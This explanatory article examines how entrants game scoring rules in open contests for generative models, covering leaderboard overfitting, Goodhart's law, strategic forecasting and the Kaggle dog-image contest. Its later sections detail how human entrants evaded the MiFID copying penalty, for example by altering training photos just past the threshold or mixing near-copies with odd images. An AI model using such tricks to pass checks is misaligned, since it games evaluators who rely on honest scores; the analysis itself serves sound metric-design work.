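# Gaming the Scoring Rules in Open Competitions for Generative Models

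## What is an open competition for generative models, and how are entries scored?

An open competition for generative models is a public contest in which anyone may submit a system that produces images, text or other content, or the content itself. The organiser scores each entry by a published procedure, called the scoring rule or metric, and ranks the entrants by score. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI competition" for a task that independent teams attempt in parallel during a fixed period, with an objective function to rank their solutions. Most of them work at Kaggle, a Google-owned platform that has hosted such contests since 2010. Some public rankings of generative models have no closing date but otherwise resemble contests, since many independent developers compete for places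 in them.

Generated content rarely has a single right answer, so the score is a proxy for the quality the organiser cares about. Gaming here means raising the score without a matching improvement in that quality, which entrants can sometimes do.

### From submission to prize

In a Kaggle contest, the organiser publishes the task and the metric, usually with some training data, and keeps the test data hidden. Each team uploads either a file of outputs or a program for the organiser to run; *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) describes both arrangements. Running the program gives the organiser more control. Sculley and colleagues explain that Kaggle can run submitted models on isolated servers without network access, so the hidden data never leave the platform.

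The platform scores the entry and posts the result on the public leaderboard, a ranking that everyone can see while the contest is open. This ranking normally uses only part of the test data. In the DrivenData forum thread *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?*, the contest platform's staff put the share at between a third and a half. The team can then revise its entry and resubmit, and each new score tells it a little more about the hidden data. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak and cites the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Kaggle slows the leak by limiting how often teams resubmit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores, according to *The Ladder* (2015).

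Kaggle usually lets a team choose two final entries before the deadline, and the better one counts. In one contest, DrivenData instead automatically used each team's best private score. When teams do choose, the choice matters because the entry at the top of the public leaderboard may be there because of quirks in the visible portion of the data.

The private leaderboard determines the final ranking, using data or a metric that entrants could not query. The final ranking differed sharply from the public one in the M5 contest, where teams forecast daily sales of Walmart products. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, recount that many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores. These teams assumed that sales would rise in June as they had in earlier years, but in June 2016 sales did not follow that pattern. Some teams from the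 public top 100 fell far down the ranking, and others that had not used the multiplier rose by thousands of places.

Upsets on that scale are unusual. Bönisch and Losaria found that across Kaggle's contests, a participant's score typically moved by 5–10% of the range of public scores when the private data replaced the public data. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) go further in *Challenge design roadmap*, writing that overfitting to the leaderboard seems to have largely disappeared since organisers began to separate a development phase from a final phase with fresh data. Two of the five researchers work at Kaggle and have some stake in that conclusion, but Bönisch and Losaria's independent count is consistent with it. However, fresh test data protect only against entries that fit the old test data too closely. If the private leaderboard uses the same formula as the public one, a trick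 that exploits the formula will work just as well on both.

The organiser's own checks come between the private ranking and the prize. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a Kaggle contest in generating pictures of dogs. Before confirming the top five, who received $2,000 each, the organisers spent two weeks reprocessing entries, read the code of leading teams and let teams contest a penalty. Some organisers ask for documents instead. The academic contests in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) ranked only entries that came with a technical report. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took submissions until 30 November 2026, requires the ten leading teams to publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

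### Scoring when many outputs are acceptable

In the Stanford contest, entrants predict whether a given AI system answered a given question correctly, and the organisers check the predictions against a record of what the system did. They use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A team that predicts 0.8 takes a penalty of 0.04 if the system was right and 0.64 if it was wrong. People can disagree about whether this is the best way to add up errors, but the correct answer for each prediction is known. This is also true of a contest in classifying photographs, where each photograph has a label.

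If the task is to generate a realistic picture of a dog, countless pictures would do, and they need not share a single pixel. Sculley and colleagues write that generative models have nearly unbounded outputs and typically no well-defined target. The traditional statistical measure is the probability that a model assigns to real examples outside its training data, but Bai and colleagues point out that many image generators cannot supply that probability. Generative adversarial networks, for instance, only produce samples. The dog contest drew 11,192 submissions of 10,000 images each, or about 112 million images, which is too many for people to judge by eye. Organisers therefore use a proxy that a computer can calculate, or that a crowd of volunteers can supply a little at a time.

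Many of the computed proxies start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an image or text. A well-trained network gives similar lists to items with similar content, so a program can measure how similar two items are by comparing their numbers.

**Distance between sets of outputs.** Instead of judging images one by one, an organiser can compare the whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which uses embeddings from an image-classification network called Inception. For each collection a program computes the average embedding, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

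FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). A lower distance is better, and it is zero when two collections have identical averages and covariances. This suits the task because no generated picture has to match a particular photograph. But a feature of the pictures affects the score only if it changes the averages or covariances of these embeddings.

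Some competitions score an entry by its similarity to a reference, which is one acceptable answer that the organiser holds for each item. In the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest in predicting how cells respond when researchers suppress a gene, the references are withheld laboratory measurements. For text and images, a common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent the entry and the reference. The organiser multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. For example, if the reference is (3, 4) and an entry is (4, 3), the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each list has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An entry at (6, 8) would score 1 because it points in the same direction as the reference, and one at (4, −3) would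 score 0 because it is at right angles to it. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same. This method penalises acceptable answers that differ from the reference and rewards odd ones whose embeddings point in the right direction.

A trained model can also score entries directly. An early example is the Inception Score, which uses the Inception network to classify each generated image. The score is high when the network gives one category a high probability for each image and the images together cover many categories. It is calculated from the average divergence between the network's category probabilities for a single image and its probabilities over the whole collection. Images can therefore score well without looking real to a person. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which tuning a model directly to the Inception Score improved the score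 but produced extremely unrealistic pictures.

**Human votes.** On LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses the site's records for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Voters can judge qualities nobody has written a formula for, and they constantly supply new prompts. But Sculley and colleagues point out that the method needs a very large number of votes, suits specialist or lengthy tasks badly, and gives results that depend on who votes.

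### Three kinds of conduct

Every serious entrant takes the metric into account, and the organiser mostly wants them to. If a contest in medical diagnosis counts all errors equally, a sensible team will minimise total errors. It will make no special effort to avoid sending sick patients home, although that mistake is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Escalante and colleagues use this case to warn organisers against choosing a metric carelessly. Concentrating on what the score rewards in this way is not gaming, because the team has done the task as the organiser defined it.

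In metric exploitation, by contrast, the entrant gains score from a property of the formula or of the scoring model, through work that contributes little or nothing to the task. It often breaks no rule. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) gives an example from outside generative modelling. The organisers wanted small robot cars to travel along a lane, but at first they measured distance from speed alone, so a car could get a high score by spinning in circles as fast as possible.

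What counts as a violation depends on the contest's rules, not its scoring formula. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) recounts that in 2015 a research team in the ImageNet contest, which ranked programs that label photographs, used several sham accounts to query the hidden test set and tuned its model on the results. The organisers banned the researchers. Organisers cannot always prove a violation. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* reports that the contest's organisers had some evidence that competitors were using multiple accounts to evade submission limits, but could not prove it and took no action.

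The border between exploiting a metric and breaking the rules can move during a contest. In the dog-image contest, the organisers banned networks that entrants had deliberately built to reproduce the training photographs, but only after a long argument about whether to allow them. Those networks affected the score in the same way before and after the ban, so a test for metric exploitation has to be based on something other than the rules.

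One practical test is to score the same entry by another reasonable measure of the task and see whether it keeps its advantage. A spinning car that leads on speed will drop to the bottom when the organiser measures progress along the lane, whereas a car that drives well should do fairly well on both.

Honest entries also change rank when the measure changes. Bai and colleagues computed FID with one image network for the public leaderboard and another for the private one. The 500 leading legitimate entries moved by an average of about 95 places between the two, and only one entry was in both top fives. A fall of fifty places in that contest would therefore not be evidence of gaming. A fall well beyond the usual movement would be, and it would be stronger evidence if other entries using the same trick fell similarly. Gamed entries can also keep their high scores. Entries that copied training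 photographs got excellent FIDs from both networks, because changing the network did not fix the weakness in the formula. The second measure should therefore differ from the first in whatever the suspected trick exploits. Scoring well on a closely related metric is only weak evidence that an entry is honest.

### Who enters, and why

More than 5,000 people from 114 countries registered for the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the organiser's announcement of the next round. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, and more than 300 made a final submission. They ranged from students to established industrial research groups. For 2026, the institute offered prizes of $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000 for the top three places, partly in computing credits.

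Hundreds of final entries compete for three prizes, so money cannot be the whole attraction. Companies gain publicity. Illumina (2026), a listed maker of DNA-sequencing machines, issued a press release on 19 November announcing that its AI laboratory had won the 2026 round. According to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, the most popular incentive for academics is the prospect of co-authoring a paper. Some contests also offer speaking invitations or jobs. Many entrants come to learn, and Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to provide tutorials and well-documented starting code for them.

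Entrants value rank as well as prizes. Kaggle awards bronze, silver and gold medals by final position, with thresholds that depend on the number of teams. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on past Kaggle contests, reports that only nine people had won medals in 75 different contests. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) reports that someone labelled one contest's entire public test set by hand within days of its launch. The organisers remarked that contestants wanted a high rank even when they won no prize, since Kaggle gave points for finishing in the top 10% or 25%.

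Vote-based rankings usually pay no money, so the reward is the position itself. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models a developer as benefiting only from first place, either overall or within a category such as models whose weights anyone can download.

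## Why can a ranked prize reward chasing the score over doing the task?

Organisers choose a metric because better work usually scores higher, but that relationship can weaken once people work on the score itself. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. This idea, now called Goodhart's law, covers several problems, and a contest can suffer from all of them. A ranked prize also creates a separate problem, even when the scoring formula has no flaw.

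### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, the simplest of which is regressional. If a score equals quality plus random error, the entries with the highest scores will tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose quality and error are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero, and vary equally. An entry that scores three points above average will then, on average, be only 1.5 points above average in quality. This happens with any inexact measure, even if nobody cheats. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LM Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and release only the top scorer, whose score would then be partly due to luck.

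Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. For example, researchers got unrealistic pictures when they tuned a model directly to the Inception Score.

In the causal version, the person who relies on the measure intervenes and so changes how it relates to the goal. For example, an organiser who notices that good stories tend to be long might tell entrants to write more, which would lengthen the stories without improving them.

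Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. The robot cars that could score well by spinning in circles are a similar case from a contest.

Any contest with a prize encourages gaming, because the prize gives entrants a reason to want a high score whether or not they care about the task. They can deliberately exploit flaws in the metric, for instance by looking for extreme outputs on which it fails.

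How much harm chasing the score does depends on the metric's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the metric and the goal differ greatly. When such large gaps are relatively common, optimising the metric can harm the goal. By that reasoning, a metric that is slightly wrong about every entry is safer than one that is usually right but very wrong about a few.

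### How effort moves to what the organiser measures

These categories explain how a score can mislead, but not how much effort an entrant will put into raising it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a way to work that out, using a model in which an employer wants a worker to do several tasks and can measure some better than others. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a bonus that rises with measured performance, and the worker decides how to divide his effort. In the simplest case, how burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total effort, so he shifts effort between tasks until one more hour earns the same in each. If the employer cannot measure a task at all, an hour spent on it earns nothing extra, and a bonus for any other task will draw effort away from it.

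Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

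A contest entrant faces a similar choice. Suppose a team has 100 hours to spend, and h hours spent improving its model add 10√h points to both the model's quality and its score. The returns diminish, so the first 25 hours add 50 points and the remaining 75 add another 50. The team has also found a trick that adds one point per hour to the score and nothing to quality.

After h hours of genuine work, the next hour adds about 5/√h points. That is more than one point until h reaches 25, when it equals the return from the trick. The team gets its highest score by switching at that point. It finishes with 50 + 75 = 125 points, compared with 100 if it had worked on the task throughout, and it has improved its model by only half as much. The best division of the 100 hours depends on how productive the trick is:

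| Points per hour from the trick | Hours on the task | Hours on the trick | Gain in quality | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 93.75 | 25 | 212.5 |

A small loophole can be harmless. In this invented example, a trick worth half a point an hour attracts no effort, because even the hundredth hour of genuine work adds that much. An organiser can therefore stop the gaming by making the trick less productive, without eliminating it. Raising the prize would not help. If a bigger prize persuaded the team that gets one point an hour from the trick to work for 200 hours, they would still do 25 hours of genuine work and spend the other 175 on the trick.

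Ranking makes matters worse for teams that would rather do the task. If the organiser paid a fixed sum per point, a team that ignored the one-point trick would earn 80% as much as a team that used it, but with a single prize for the top score, it would earn nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage can be the best contract when the unmeasured task is essential, even if the worker does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it. A contest organiser cannot easily copy this solution, since many entrants come for the ranking. The model also shows that employers can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the right one. In a contest, this would mean banning tricks that raise the score without doing the task. A bonus also does less harm if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, so a large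 prize is fairly safe where the easiest way to raise the score is to build a better model.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* uses a related model to examine whether chatbots become more alike or more specialised when their developers compete on a common leaderboard. In the model, developers divide costly resources among capabilities and differ in how efficiently they can improve each one.

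### What ranking does to honest forecasts

Probability forecasts make it possible to see what a ranked prize does when the metric itself is sound. A scoring rule for forecasts is strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes, and a worse one with any other report. The Brier score has this property. If she believes that an event has probability p and reports q, her expected loss is

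p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

as Aldous (2019) sets out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever she reports, and (q − p)² is zero only if q = p. An organiser who pays her according to this score gives her no reason to lie.

Suppose ten forecasters compete for one prize, which they split if they tie, and all believe that an event has probability 0.6. If they all report 0.6, each has an expected share of 0.10. If one reports 1.0 instead, his expected loss rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but he wins outright whenever the event happens, because his loss is then 0 and everyone else's is 0.16. His expected share therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Reporting 0.61 would work just as well against nine honest rivals, since it would also be the closest report if the event happened.

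The others can also misreport. In one stable outcome, six forecasters report 1.0 and four report 0. The six share the prize if the event happens and the four share it if not, so everyone's expected share is again 0.10. Anyone who switched between 1.0 and 0 would expect less, and anyone who went back to 0.6 would never win. Nobody reports what they believe, although the average of the ten reports is still 0.6. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) also finds dishonest reporting in forecasting contests where all the entrants share a belief and know they share it.

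In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed two forecasters who report the probability of the same event and care about both a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. The paper shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to zero or one than they believe is right. It also shows how someone who uses the forecasts can adjust them afterwards.

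Exaggeration makes it harder to pick out the best forecaster. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give the example of an event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice cannot win even though her forecast is exactly right.

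Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest in predicting American college basketball games. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote his account of how he modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues object that this takes effort away from forecasting and makes the forecasts less truthful. They also cite a model in which the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones, but add that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

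*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honest reporting is not always the best way to win a forecasting contest, even a long one in which luck should even out. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while her rivals know nothing and believe 0.5 each time. She is far ahead, and her main risk is an unlucky run. Moving her reports towards 0.5 lowers her expected score but makes her total less variable. If the true probabilities are all 0.9 or 0.1 and there are at least 32 events, she has a better chance of winning by reporting 0.7 and 0.3 than by reporting close to the truth.

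Forecasters who are behind should instead exaggerate to make their scores more variable. Monroe and colleagues show that two well-matched rivals will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough of each other's reports. They expect even good forecasters to exaggerate in a larger group, because each has to beat the best of the others. They suggest that organisers show less on the leaderboard, so that entrants don't learn they are far ahead or far behind. They also conjecture that the best forecaster will still usually win if there are enough events. If that is right, strategic reporting harms the forecasts more than the choice of winner.

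### Restoring honesty with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner without any randomness, honesty cannot always be strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can submit infinitely many different reports, but there are only finitely many possible winners, so different reports must sometimes lead to the same result. Their solution is to draw the winner at random and give better forecasters better odds. They call it the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

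1/n + (1/n) × (R_i − the average R of the others),

where R is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier loss. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which goes up or down according to how they did relative to the rest. The idea of subtracting the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who used it to set payments. A forecaster's own report has no effect on the others' average, so the best she can do is maximise her own expected score, which means telling the truth.

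The forecaster who reported 1.0 in the earlier example would now do worse than his honest rivals. If the event happens, he wins with probability 0.10 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.84) = 0.116. If it does not, he wins with probability 0.10 + 0.10 × (0 − 0.64) = 0.036. He believes the event has probability 0.6, so his overall chance of winning is 0.084, compared with 0.10 if he had reported honestly.

The drawback of ELF is that the best forecaster usually loses, because no entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 20% with ten entrants and 0.2% with a thousand. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose a variant called I-ELF, which runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. But I-ELF guarantees honesty only if entrants believe that one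 event carries no information about the others. Both versions also need a score with upper and lower limits, which rules out the widely used logarithmic score.

Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events I-ELF needs to find a good winner grows roughly as n log n, and they propose a different lottery in which it grows only as log n. A forecaster's chance of winning this lottery is proportional to exp(ηS), where S is her total score and η is a small number that the organiser sets. Because η is small, changing one forecast changes her chance of winning almost in proportion to its effect on her score. Reporting her exact belief is no longer optimal, but any report more than 4η away from it is worse for her than some alternative.

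The basketball contest that Landgraf won had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. Frongillo and colleagues' formulas give the number of events that would be enough to guarantee a near-best winner with 95% probability. If near-best means a mean squared error within 0.1 of the lowest, the results for 442 forecasters are:

| How the organiser picks the winner | Are forecasts honest? | Events that suffice |
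|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Only by assumption | about 1,800 |
| Exponential lottery | Approximately | about 196,000 |
| I-ELF | Yes, if events are independent | about 2.3 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a real contest might need far fewer events. Still, the basketball contest had only about 1% of the events that the exponential lottery would need for its guarantee.

A competition needs even more events when their outcomes are related. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) find in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* that if each event can depend strongly on a block of up to b events, the exponential lottery's guarantee requires about b² times as many events. If all the events always have the same outcome, no number is enough, because the organiser has in effect observed only one.

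More recent work has looked for other conditions under which contests reward honesty. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends I-ELF to forecasts made over multiple rounds, and keeps honest reporting strictly optimal for forecasters who plan ahead. *WOMAC* (2025) describes a contest in which an oracle supplies the ground truth and the closest report wins. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this contest if the forecasters' beliefs and errors are symmetrical in certain ways. In the ten-forecaster example, reporting 1.0 would bring no advantage if the organiser could compare the reports with a true probability of 0.6.

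### How far the comparison with generated content goes

Generative contests also give most of the reward to the top few places, and their scores depend partly on luck. A team that is behind therefore has a reason to submit a risky entry, even if a safer one would score higher on average. The scoring formula can add to this incentive, as it did in a prompt-guessing contest that cubed its similarity scores.

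But the team dividing its 100 hours is a better model of most generative contests than the ten forecasters are. A team that generates pictures of dogs mainly decides where to put its effort, and it has no belief to report truthfully or untruthfully, as a forecaster does. Witkowski and colleagues also distinguish forecasting competitions from innovation contests, in which entrants choose how hard to work and the organiser wants the best possible solution.

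The metrics also differ in how many entries can get the best score. The Brier score has exactly one best report for any given belief, but many different sets of pictures can get a perfect FID, including a copy of the real photographs. Paying forecasters by their Brier scores instead of their rank would remove their reason to exaggerate. Paying image teams by FID would still reward copying, and a lottery like ELF would give the copied entry the best odds.

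More test data would not solve this either. The forecaster who reports 1.0 accepts a worse expected score for a better chance of winning, so more events tend to expose his exaggeration. But a team that exploits the metric improves its expected score, so more data scored with the same metric will only make its lead look more secure.

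## How did entrants turn memorised photographs into good image scores?

Kaggle's Generative Dog Images contest ran for two months in 2019 and asked entrants to generate realistic pictures of dogs. Bai and colleagues designed the contest and believe it was the first large one for generative models. The metric was a modified version of FID. FID gives excellent scores to copies of real photographs, and the designers expected copying, so they added a penalty for it. Some entrants still wrote programs that reproduced the training pictures.

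Entrants received 20,579 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Over the two months, 924 teams made 11,192 submissions. Entrants submitted code, and Kaggle ran it. *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019), the organisers' workshop summary, describes this format as new. Each program had nine hours on one graphics processor to train a model and produce 10,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. It could not resume training from an earlier run, and it had no internet access, so it could not download more dog photographs or an already trained model. But every program needed the training photographs to learn from, and these restrictions did not stop it from copying them into its output.

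### Why copies get a good FID

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID, which adds the gap between the average embeddings of the real and generated pictures to the gap between the spreads of those embeddings. Bai and colleagues print the formula with Σ_r Σ_r instead of Σ_r Σ_g, the product of the two covariance matrices. This must be a misprint, because the second term would then reduce to Tr(Σ_g − Σ_r), which can be negative.

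The formula is easier to follow if the embedding has only one number. It then becomes

(m_r − m_g)² + (d_r − d_g)²,

where m is the average and d is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the real photographs have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose pictures have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that produces the same convincing dog every time might match the average of 5, but its standard deviation would be 0, so it would get 0 + 4 = 4. FID therefore penalises a lack of variety as well as unrealistic pictures. Real Inception embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so the full formula needs covariance matrices instead of single standard deviations.

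Heusel and colleagues used only averages and covariances for practical reasons, since fully comparing two collections would need many more statistics. The formula does not account for whether a picture is new. On the contest's public leaderboard, the organisers compared each entry with the training photographs, so returning all 20,579 would have given an FID of exactly zero, and a random 10,000 would have scored only a little worse.

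*Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) measured how large this advantage can be. A generative adversarial network (GAN) had an FID of 38.6, while a memorised training set had 0.51. When both were compared with test pictures from outside the training set, the GAN's score was still 38.6 and the memorised set's rose only to 5.63. Colin Raffel co-wrote both that paper and the contest paper, which may help explain why the organisers expected copying.

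The original tests of FID could not have revealed the problem, because every test treated undamaged photographs as the ideal. Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of faces, and found that FID rose steadily with the damage. The older Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way, which was a good reason to prefer FID.

### The penalty for copying

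The organisers multiplied FID by a penalty and called the result the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance, or MiFID. To calculate it, a program compares the embedding g of each generated picture with the embedding t of every training photograph and keeps the distance to the closest one. It then averages these distances over all N generated pictures:

s = (1/N) Σ_g min_t (1 − |cos(g, t)|).

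Here cos is cosine similarity, so s is zero if every generated picture has the same embedding as some training photograph. The penalty applies only if s is below a threshold, τ:

MiFID = FID × 1/(s + ε) if s < τ, and MiFID = FID otherwise.

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The invented entries below show the effect of a threshold of 0.2. Lower scores are better.

| Entry | FID | s | FID multiplied by | MiFID |
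|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly altered copies | 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |
| Honest generator | 60 | 0.30 | 1 | 60 |
| More heavily altered copies | 25 | 0.21 | 1 | 25 |

The penalty puts the lightly altered copies far behind the honest generator, although their FID is three times better. But the third entry wins because its creator changed the photographs just enough to pass the threshold. An entry just below 0.2 has its score multiplied by about five, while the score of one just above is unchanged. An entrant could also exploit the fact that s is an average. If half the pictures were near-copies with a distance of 0.02 and the other half were odd pictures with a distance of 0.40, the average would be 0.21 and the entry would avoid the penalty.

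### Four ways to reproduce the training photographs

The organisers read the code of the 1,000 highest-ranked entries and labelled the methods they found. The crudest programs cropped, warped or blended the training photographs, or added noise to them, and submitted the results. These were the easiest to spot, and MiFID alone detected most of them.

Some entrants used a neural network as a lookup table. They assigned each training photograph its own input, such as a list of 20,579 numbers in which one number is 1 and the rest are 0, and trained the network to return the right photograph for each input. Reviewers could recognise this fairly easily because the code did not have the usual structure of a GAN.

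Others used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Given the training photographs, it produced slightly degraded copies, and the degradation helped avoid the penalty. One kind, the variational autoencoder, is also a legitimate generator. Its second half produces new pictures when given random numbers, but roughly reconstructs the training set when given the compressed training photographs. The network can be identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to check where the second half's inputs come from.

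The most elaborate method was the memorisation GAN. In an ordinary GAN, a generator turns random numbers into pictures while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. The two are trained in alternation. To build a memorisation GAN, entrants first trained the discriminator on the training photographs alone, so that it learned only to recognise those photographs. They then froze it and trained the generator to produce pictures it would recognise, using one fixed input for each photograph instead of random numbers. The finished generator returned a training photograph for each input. Bai and colleagues cite Chris Deotte's version, published on Kaggle as "Dog Memorizer GAN".

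Memorisation GANs were among the best-scoring entries, and the organisers banned them only after a long argument. Bai and colleagues do not report what each side said, but a ban was clearly hard to word. A memorisation GAN could learn from the supplied photographs within the nine hours, and it had the components of a standard generative model, so a rule about what a program must contain would have allowed it. Banning it meant judging programs by whether their designers meant them to reproduce the training set.

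### Separating copies from honest entries

For the private leaderboard, the organisers replaced Inception with NASNet, another network trained to classify ImageNet pictures. They also added dog photographs to the reference set from a private collection and from the internet. During the contest they kept the details vague so that entrants could not tune their programs to the final metric.

They did not pick NASNet because its scores agreed better with human judgements of quality. They followed the common assumption that FID comes out much the same with any good network, and looked for the one that best separated copies from honest entries. They roughly labelled a sample of submissions, calculated s for each with several networks, and chose the network with the largest value of

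d = min_τ Σ (s − τ)²,

where the sum runs over the sampled entries. This formula has a flaw, at least as printed, because it does not use the labels. The τ that minimises the sum is simply the average of s, so d measures how widely the distances vary. A network could do well on it even if copies and honest entries overlapped completely. In this case the choice worked. The distances covered about twice as wide a range with NASNet as with Inception, and the two groups formed separate peaks with only a little mixing between them.

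The organisers set the final threshold after submissions closed, choosing the value that best divided the two groups. This let them fit it to the actual entries, and entrants could not alter a copy to land just above the threshold because it had not yet been set. But an honest entrant could lose places under a limit that the organisers had not fixed when the entry went in. Bai and colleagues argue that the process was still fair because entrants could appeal against a penalty.

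Appeals dealt with honest entries that the formula had penalised. To find copies that had escaped the penalty, the organisers needed people who understood generative models well to read the code. They aimed to remove deliberate copying from the top 100 teams, because those teams received rewards. They adjusted the threshold until they were comfortable that it caught most copiers below that rank, and they estimate that this made the review about five times faster. MiFID therefore served mainly to reduce the reviewers' work, and Bai and colleagues recommend it for that purpose in contests, not as a general replacement for FID.

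After the organisers removed the copies, the most successful designs were BigGAN, SAGAN and StyleGAN, all fairly recent at the time. A modified version of DCGAN, an older and simpler design, also reached the private top ten. Participants said afterwards that, with only nine hours available, training a larger model for fewer passes through the data could work better than training a smaller one for more.

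### Did honest entries memorise too?

Bai and colleagues also examined 500 entries that the reviewers had labelled as legitimate. The correlation between FID and s was above 0.95 on both leaderboards, so the entries with the best FIDs also produced the pictures closest to the training photographs. They concluded that unintentional memorisation is a serious and possibly widespread problem in generative modelling.

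The correlation could have another cause. A better generator's pictures look more like real dogs, so they are closer to any collection of real dog photographs, including the training set. Bai and colleagues accept that this would produce some correlation, but argue that it should vanish among the top 100 entries, where people could barely see differences in quality, yet it remained high. However, they also print samples from entries ranked between first and hundredth, and remark that the quality visibly declines. If so, quality differences could still explain at least part of the correlation within the top 100.

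FID and s also share inputs. The organisers calculated both from the same network's embeddings, and the training photographs made up all of the public reference set and part of the private one. A generated picture with an unusual embedding will tend to raise both numbers, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

A more direct test would compare how close the generated images are to the training photographs and to other dog photographs that the model had never seen. If the model was copying, its images should be noticeably closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues do not report this comparison, but Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, made a similar one for two other measures of memorisation, the C_T score and AuthPct. For models trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures, they replaced the training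 pictures with unseen test pictures in the calculations. The results hardly changed, so both measures were mostly picking up something other than memorisation. Stein and colleagues suspect that the C_T score was picking up a lack of variety and AuthPct was picking up picture quality. They did not test s, but it is also based on closeness to the training set and could have the same weakness.

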